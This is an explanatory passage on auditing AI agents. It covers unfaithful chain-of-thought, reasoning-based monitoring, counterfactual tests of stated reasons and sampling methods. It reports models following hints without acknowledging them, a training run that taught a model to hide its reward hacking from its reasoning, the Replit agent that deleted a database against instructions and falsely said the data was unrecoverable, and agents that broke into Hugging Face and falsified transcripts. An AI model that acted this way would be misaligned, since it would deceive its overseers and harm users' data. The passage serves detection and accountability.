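Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got 60 difficult science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The main measure was:

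unacknowledged following = share of questions where the model chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint − share where it chose that option with no hint

For simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

Complex hints pointed to a wrong answer that the model had to work out, for example by solving an arithmetic expression. With these hints, the rate of following a hint without acknowledging it fell close to zero for most models. It was 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which was given a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but nearly always acknowledged them in its reasoning.

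The likely explanation is that a model has to write out a calculation it can't do internally, so the hint appears in the text. Dhoot and colleagues couldn't rule out another explanation, that models are less likely to use a hint when they have to work through it openly.

If the first explanation is right, reasoning text is better evidence for some decisions than for others. An agent that reconciles 40 accounts probably has to write down much of its working. Treating "tidy" as permission to delete takes no calculation, so the decision to delete the table resembles the cases with simple hints, where the reasoning text was least reliable.

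An auditor also needs results for the particular model, because how often a model followed hints didn't predict whether it acknowledged them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but ranked in the middle of the group for how often it left them out of its reasoning. GPT-5.5 left them out most often, although it followed them only moderately often.

The results were somewhat better than the theory predicts. Dhoot and colleagues tried five kinds of complex hint, some of which certain models could solve without writing anything down. Even so, for each kind of hint, every model followed the hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time. They suspect that training encourages models to write out more than they need to. If so, different training could remove the habit.

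This result comes from quiz questions, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. A change in how models work could also weaken it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A model that can work out more internally has to write down less of its reasoning.

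Similar gaps have appeared in tasks closer to real decisions. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 play a stock trader and gave it inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it usually hid the real reason from its manager. In other research they cite, the inputs that models said had mattered in financial classification tasks didn't match the ones that had driven their answers.

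### How training changes the text

Dhoot and colleagues also tested one open model, OLMo-3, after successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, it followed simple hints most often but was also most open about doing so. It often derived the correct answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and then gave the hinted answer. After the next stage, which used preferences between pairs of answers, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it more often built an argument for the hinted answer and presented the argument as its own. The last stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, didn't restore the earlier openness.

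In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems taught a model to use hints without mentioning them. Three-quarters of the hints were correct, so the model could score about 75% by copying them. It increasingly copied the wrong ones too, while its reasoning seldom mentioned any hint. Four changes to the training each made the model mention hints much more often, so a company can also train a model to be more open about them.

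The clearest evidence comes from an accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. At the beginning of training, the model didn't mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took. By the end, the share had risen to 36.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

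Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. An auditor who only searched the reasoning for such words would have concluded that the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the penalty did not have access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any released model, so the 36.4% figure is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon.

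An auditor should therefore ask the provider whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. If the agent's reasoning mentions an improper influence, as in "The user has not approved this, but it will save space," the auditor has a strong lead, but the auditor can conclude very little from the absence of such a mention.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

A real case similar to the deleted-table example shows how far an agent's later account can be trusted. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the data in the live database, which covered more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation that followed, and Replit's chief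 executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly.

| The agent's account | What other evidence showed | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted live data without permission | Lemkin found the data missing, and Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted it | True |
| Nobody could restore the data | Lemkin tried the restore function, and it worked | False |
| It had panicked when its queries returned nothing | Masad confirmed that an agent working in development had been able to change the live database | Unconfirmed, and incomplete at best |

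The false statement about restoring the data was the most dangerous, because someone who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. It was also the easiest to check, and trying the restore function showed that it was false.

The agent's claim that it panicked is harder to assess. Empty query results may well have preceded the command, and a query log could confirm that. But "panicked" adds nothing an auditor could test, and it makes the deletion sound like a nervous employee's mistake. Masad gave a more useful explanation, which was that the agent's development work was not separated from the live database. Replit began introducing that separation after the incident. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was also only text in a conversation, and no setting enforced it.

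The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's screenshots and Masad's statements, so outsiders can't reconstruct every command. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a coding agent's deletion of a production database as one of the cases their Flight Recorder should handle. They say an investigator has to establish which tool call ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a person approved it. The investigator could learn all three from a good decision record without asking the agent.

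### Whether to store reasoning text

People who design logs for agents disagree about whether to include reasoning text. Those in favour want the log to show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its choices, none of which appears in a list of tool calls. If the agent considered backing up "orders_old" and decided against it, only the reasoning text would mention the backup, and a replay might not reproduce that text.

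Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the Flight Recorder, partly because its form is unstable and providers' contracts may prohibit logging it. They add that reasoning may contain private information or reveal a provider's intellectual property.

The contract is decisive where it applies. Instability is a good reason not to build automatic searches or compliance checks on the wording, but it is a weaker objection to storage, because an auditor can read an old text whatever its format. Privacy is a serious concern because an agent may copy a customer's message or a password into its reasoning. But tool results can contain the same kind of data, and the Flight Recorder already stores those. Encrypting each record's contents separately protects both.

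A better objection is that readers may trust an agent's stated reasons too much. They are the only part of the log that reads like an explanation, so a busy reviewer may stop there. Ren and colleagues call stated reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". They place it in the lowest of their five levels of evidence, alongside what auditors call management representations, the assurances that a company's managers give about their own business. The higher levels, in ascending order, are the firm's logs of orders and tool calls, reruns of the decision, inspection of the model, and confirmation from outsiders such as a broker.

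The sensible compromise is to store the text where the contract allows it, in encrypted form and apart from the facts, and to label it as a claim. For the deleted table, the label might be:

| Label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Written by | The agent's model, with its version |
| Position | Before the delete command |
| Form | Full text, not a summary |
| Status | Claim; nobody has tested it |

The form of the reasoning matters because some providers return only a summary, and summarizing can also leave things out. If the contract bars storing the reasoning, the record should note that it existed and that the company didn't keep it. Otherwise, an auditor might assume that the agent wrote none.

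An investigator's report can still quote the reasoning, as long as each factual statement in the report is supported by another record. "The agent deleted the table because it was a leftover copy" doesn't meet that standard, but "Before the deletion, the agent wrote that the table was a leftover copy" does, because the stored text is good evidence of what the agent wrote.

### Changing the fact that the rationale cites

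An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the decision again. If the agent deleted a table because the table's name ended in "_old", it should delete the table less often when the name is changed to one without that ending.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to thousands of unexpected model behaviours. In one example, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

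For the deleted table, the test has five steps:

1. Choose one fact that the rationale cites, and decide in advance how large a change in the result would count.
2. Restore the database and the conversation as they stood before the agent wrote its reasoning.
3. Let the agent continue 30 times with the original name, resetting the database each time.
4. Rename the table everywhere it appears, change nothing else, and run another 30 attempts.
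5. Compare how often the agent deletes the table.

The auditor has to remove the original reasoning in step 2 because the agent might otherwise follow its earlier sentence about "_old" despite the table's new name. The new name should be neutral, such as "orders_b". A name like "orders_live" would add a reason to keep the table, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had responded to that reason or to the removal of "_old".

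Karvonen and colleagues offer a reasonable standard for step 1. They counted an edit as changing a behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted after trivial rewording. An auditor can check for such shifts by making an irrelevant edit, such as renaming a different table, and rerunning the test.

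Suppose the agent deletes "orders_old" in 18 of 30 attempts and "orders_b" in 2 of 30. The deletion rate is 53 percentage points lower for "orders_b", with a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 70. This shows that the name, which the agent cited in its rationale, strongly influences the decision under these conditions. It doesn't show that the rationale was complete, since the word "tidy" may have mattered just as much. Nor does it show that the deletion was justified, even if the rationale was faithful, because a table's name is poor evidence that nobody needs it.

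Now suppose the agent deletes "orders_b" in 17 of 30 attempts. The name apparently made little difference, but the rationale could still be true. The query result might also have shown that the table was unused, and either fact could have been enough on its own. The auditor can check by changing both. If the rate falls only when both are changed, the rationale gave one of two sufficient reasons. If it stays at about 60%, neither fact explains the deletion.

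Thirty attempts under each name are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. With 18 and 17 deletions, the true difference could be as large as 27 percentage points. Running 300 attempts under each name would narrow the margin of error to about 8 points either way.

A different edit tests whether the written reasoning had an effect. The auditor leaves the table's name alone, deletes the sentence about it from the stored reasoning, and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent still deletes the table just as often, it didn't need that sentence, although the name may have influenced it anyway. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often kept the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted the models' reasoning.

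All these tests require access to the original model, so a company that rents one should run them before the provider retires it. Tools that read a model's internal activity cannot yet replace these tests. Karvonen and colleagues gave three such tools to an AI system that had to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, and none improved its predictions.

The auditor should also change some facts that the rationale doesn't mention, because a model can leave out the most important one, as happened in the hint experiments. Karvonen and colleagues found that one model was willing to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review because of a line in its standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Their automated investigator tried 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour, which cost roughly $1 to $2. A company couldn't do this for every decision an agent makes,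 but it could easily afford to when an agent deletes a table.

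## Carrying out the audit

Replaying a decision and testing its reasons takes too long to do for every payment, so an auditor works on a sample. The auditor states the claim and what would refute it, draws the sample, retrieves the records, compares them with a second source, replays the decisions, tests the reasons, and reports what couldn't be determined from the evidence. The order is fixed because skipping ahead produces misleading results. For example, if an input is missing, the auditor may learn nothing about the model from a replay that ends in approval.

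### Stating the claim

"Our fraud checks are fully auditable" is too vague for any evidence to refute. Zhao counts a claim as auditable only if someone specifies four things before reading the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the declined payments, the company and the auditor might agree on this:

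| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For at least 99% of declined payments, an auditor can reach the same outcome from the stored record |
| Policy | Fraud rules version 30, threshold set 12 |
| Decisions and period | Every payment declined from 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Records and writers | Decision records (fraud service); request log (payment gateway, which another team runs) |
| Verdict from 300 declines | No failures: supported. Seven or more: contradicted. One to six: undecided |
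| Out of reach | Whether the customers were fraudsters |

The wording of the claim determines how to count a missing record. Here it counts as a failure, because nobody can work out the outcome without the record. If the claim were that every declined payment had reached the threshold, a missing record would leave it unknown whether that payment had.

Rewriting a claim this way often narrows it. In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The version an auditor can check covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent in March, and requires approval on a separate authorisation server. One email contradicts this version because the user had only clicked a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. A looser policy might have accepted the click, so both sides should agree on the policy first.

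Zhao's method doesn't include sampling. A sample can refute a claim about every decision but can't support one, because the exception may be among the decisions outside the sample. The claim in the table therefore covers "at least 99%" of decisions.

### How many decisions to draw

Suppose 1% of declined payments fail the test. A randomly chosen one then passes with probability 0.99, and the probability that 300 all pass is:

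0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

If all 300 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. To rule out a failure rate of *p*, the auditor needs about 3/*p* decisions without a failure, or 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the true rate were 1%, seven or more failures would occur in only about 3% of samples, so in the worksheet seven or more failures count as contradicting the claim. A larger sample makes an undecided result less likely. A sample of 3,000 payments could include up to 20 failures and still support the claim.

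Even if an audit finds no failures, there could still be many. If a company decides on 5,000 payments a second and declines 0.5% of them, failures in 1% of the declines would amount to 21,600 a day.

The auditor should draw the sample from the gateway's list of requests. A sample from the record store would leave out any payment without a decision record, so the audit would never find a missing one. The company should also hand over the list, or its hash, before anyone knows which payments the auditor will pick. Otherwise, the company could repair the chosen records first.

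### Groups that need their own samples

At a decline rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 300 payments would contain only one or two declines. Three other groups are easy to miss even in a sample of declines or removals.

If staff override one decline in 1,000, a sample of 300 declines has only a 26% chance of including any overrides. Overrides need separate attention because a person typed part of the record and the auditor has to judge both the original decision and the change.

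A rounding difference or a slightly wrong input can reverse the outcome when a score is borderline. If 2% of removed videos scored between 0.80 and 0.82, a sample of 300 removals would include about six of them. An auditor could find that nearly all removals are stable and still learn almost nothing about cases like the one at 0.81.

For rare and severe outcomes, such as an agent deleting a table in a live database, the auditor should check every case. A company with 40 such deletions a year can review all of them, and a failure rate of only 1% across all tool calls would not reduce the harm to someone whose table was deleted.

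The auditor has to report these groups separately or weight them by size. Suppose 30 of 300 sampled overrides fail and none of 300 sampled ordinary declines do. Pooling the samples would give a failure rate of 5%, but overrides make up only one decline in 1,000, so their failures add about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. The 10% failure rate among overrides still needs action.

### A report on 300 declined payments

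The auditor asks for the 300 records by a set deadline and checks their hashes against the published roots. The next step is to compare each outcome with the gateway's log, since the fraud service's own log can't reveal what it left out. Then the auditor replays each complete record and runs the reason test that both sides chose in advance. Suppose the results are:

| Step | Passed | Rate among those that reached the step | 95% confidence interval |
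|---|---|---|---|
| Record found | 294 of 300 | 98.0% | 95.7% to 99.1% |
| Record complete | 285 of 294 | 96.9% | 94.3% to 98.4% |
| Same outcome on replay | 276 of 285 | 96.8% | 94.1% to 98.3% |
| Reason code upheld | 240 of 276 | 87.0% | 82.5% to 90.4% |

The evidence contradicts the claim because the auditor couldn't reach the same outcome for 24 of the 300 payments. If the company had also claimed that at least 90% of its reason codes were accurate, that claim would be undecided, since 90% is just inside the last interval.

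The 24 payments that never reached the reason test are undecided, so the report should give the rate for the whole sample as a range, from 80% if none of their reason codes were accurate to 88% if all were. It should also name what would have settled each undecided case, such as "the device field for these four payments" or "the gateway's log for 14:00 to 15:00 on 9 September".

Each kind of failure needs a different repair. The six missing records suggest a crash if they all come from the same minute, but they suggest tampering if they come from different days and all involve one employee. The nine incomplete records may all lack the same input, which someone forgot to store. The nine changed outcomes may come from a wrong model version. Reason codes account for 36 of the 60 failures, so the company should probably start there.

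A single "auditability score" would hide all this. The simplest version is the share of payments that passed every step, which is 240 out of 300, or 80%. A second company that had lost 60 records but passed everything else would also score 80%, although it couldn't account for a fifth of its declines. Averaging the four rates would be no better, because it would put the second company slightly ahead, at 95.0% compared with 94.7% for the first.

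Zhao reports a real case of this problem from a test of rules that flag AI agents with more permissions than their tasks need. The rules scored 0.654 overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, but their scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the six data sources. On two sources, they did slightly worse than flagging every agent.

### Practice drills

Before a real dispute arises, a company can test whether its records are usable by planting faults and asking someone to find them. The person planting them might delete one record, swap the model version in another and attach the wrong reason code to a third. The faults should go into a copy of the records, because planting them in the live store would damage real evidence.

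Suppose the auditors find 18 of 20 planted faults among 300 records and wrongly flag 3 of the 280 sound ones. The detection rate is 90%, but with only 20 faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Zhao suggests also scoring how often auditors correctly answer "undecidable" and how long each check takes. The "undecidable" score matters because an auditor who accuses the company whenever a field is blank would catch every planted violation. Zhao hasn't yet tried such a test.

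A drill can also cover a fault that spreads. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical trading agent that reads a false headline on day 1 and stores the belief that a company's outlook is good. It buys the company's shares on days 3 and 5 because of that belief, and makes an unrelated bond trade on day 4. A successful review traces the loss back to the headline, identifies both share purchases and excludes the bond trade. A payment company could run a similar drill with a device lookup that failed for 20 minutes.

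The Flight Recorder search test by Bindschaedler and colleagues was also a drill with planted incidents. Searching structured fields for the safety check on a harmful command had a precision (the share of search results that are correct) of 1.0, compared with 0.013 for text search. The researchers also could not link the events into a chain of causes using the plain log. Structured fields did equally well without the hash chain, so the improvement came from how the recorder organised the facts, not from the cryptography.

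These figures come from single runs, the researchers wrote the queries themselves, and no independent investigators used the recorder. Some of the gain may also come from the search software. The test supports storing facts in separate fields, but it doesn't show how much faster a real investigation would be.

Drill scores can be much higher than scores on real incidents. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a program to find the step at which an agent's run went wrong. The program picked the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of runs with natural failures. Some of the gap arose because the natural runs were longer, with about 27 candidate steps each instead of six, and the program had far fewer of them to learn from. Still, a company shouldn't expect to match its drill score in a real incident. It can make drills more realistic by replanting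 faults from its own past incidents.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in an investigation led by METR, an independent AI evaluation group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about which records the investigators had.

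The investigators had a copy of a message board that the agents had used, with 1.2 million entries containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't replay anything with it.

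With two records, METR could test whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely agent for six more. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is a reasonable best estimate, but one miss in 100 is also consistent with nearly 5% coming from other agents. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that they contained only a little over 90% of the activity.

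An earlier set of about 285 transcripts contained much less of the relevant activity, only about 30% by the same kind of tracing. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR warned in a draft that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI then supplied the larger set. Without the message board, the investigators would have found it much harder to tell how much was missing.

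With the larger set, METR could count the participants (about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack), put the main events in order and work out who had written and read particular messages. It couldn't answer every question, partly because some communication had taken place outside the board. Over 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified entries. The ones METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones, or that agents had edited the board before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI supplied all the data, chose the dates to investigate and could remove confidential details from the published account. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested.

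### Language models as assistant auditors

METR's investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR thinks it couldn't have done the work in the time available without them. But the agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading, though the investigators noticed no such case.

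Dai and colleagues measured what models can learn from an agent's log. Three models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. With only the final code, they named it in at most 17% of runs. Models can therefore help an auditor find out quickly what a long log is about.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. The researchers asked each model which of its citations rested on something other than the agent's own words, then checked the answers with a fixed rule.

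| Model | Citations it considered corroborated | Citations the rule found corroborated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |

Between 4% and 15% of the passages the models quoted weren't in the material. Giving the models the separate ledger along with the log hardly changed how often they named the fault, but a simple script that compared the two caught nearly every alteration. Newer models may read more carefully, but no reader can detect an omission that left no trace in the log.

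Ren and colleagues propose a division of labour that fits this evidence. Ordinary software stores the records, runs the replays and compares the sources. A language model with read-only access then sorts the cases and drafts findings, and it must cite the identifier of each record it relies on. It should belong to a different model family from the agent under audit, since two copies of one model may miss the same problems. A person checks the cited records, not just the summary, and signs the report. Nobody has tested the whole design yet. A simple script could also be added to reject any finding whose quotation doesn't appear in the cited record.

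### How record-keeping changes what people write

Employees who know an auditor will read their records may write them differently. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful with customer details or had started to take documentation seriously.

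In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 23 respondents said that employees had resisted the record-keeping or tried to avoid it. One had seen people make "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reverse the changes after the audit. The researchers recruited respondents online and relied on their accounts of their workplaces, so the survey shows that such behaviour happens but can't show how common it is.

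People also act differently when they know someone is watching. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on recording in emergency care, cites hand hygiene rates among clinicians of 3.75 events an hour under observation and 1.48 without it. An auditor who announces in August that the audit will cover September may see an unusually careful month. It is better to choose the audit period after it has ended.

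Tamper-evident storage would expose the employees who changed their data and changed it back, because both edits would leave a mismatch. It would not expose an entry that was slanted from the start. If a moderator restores a removed video and types "news footage" as the reason, the auditor has to watch the video to check. Fields that software fills in at the moment of decision are harder to slant, so the auditor should spend most of the time checking the fields people type.
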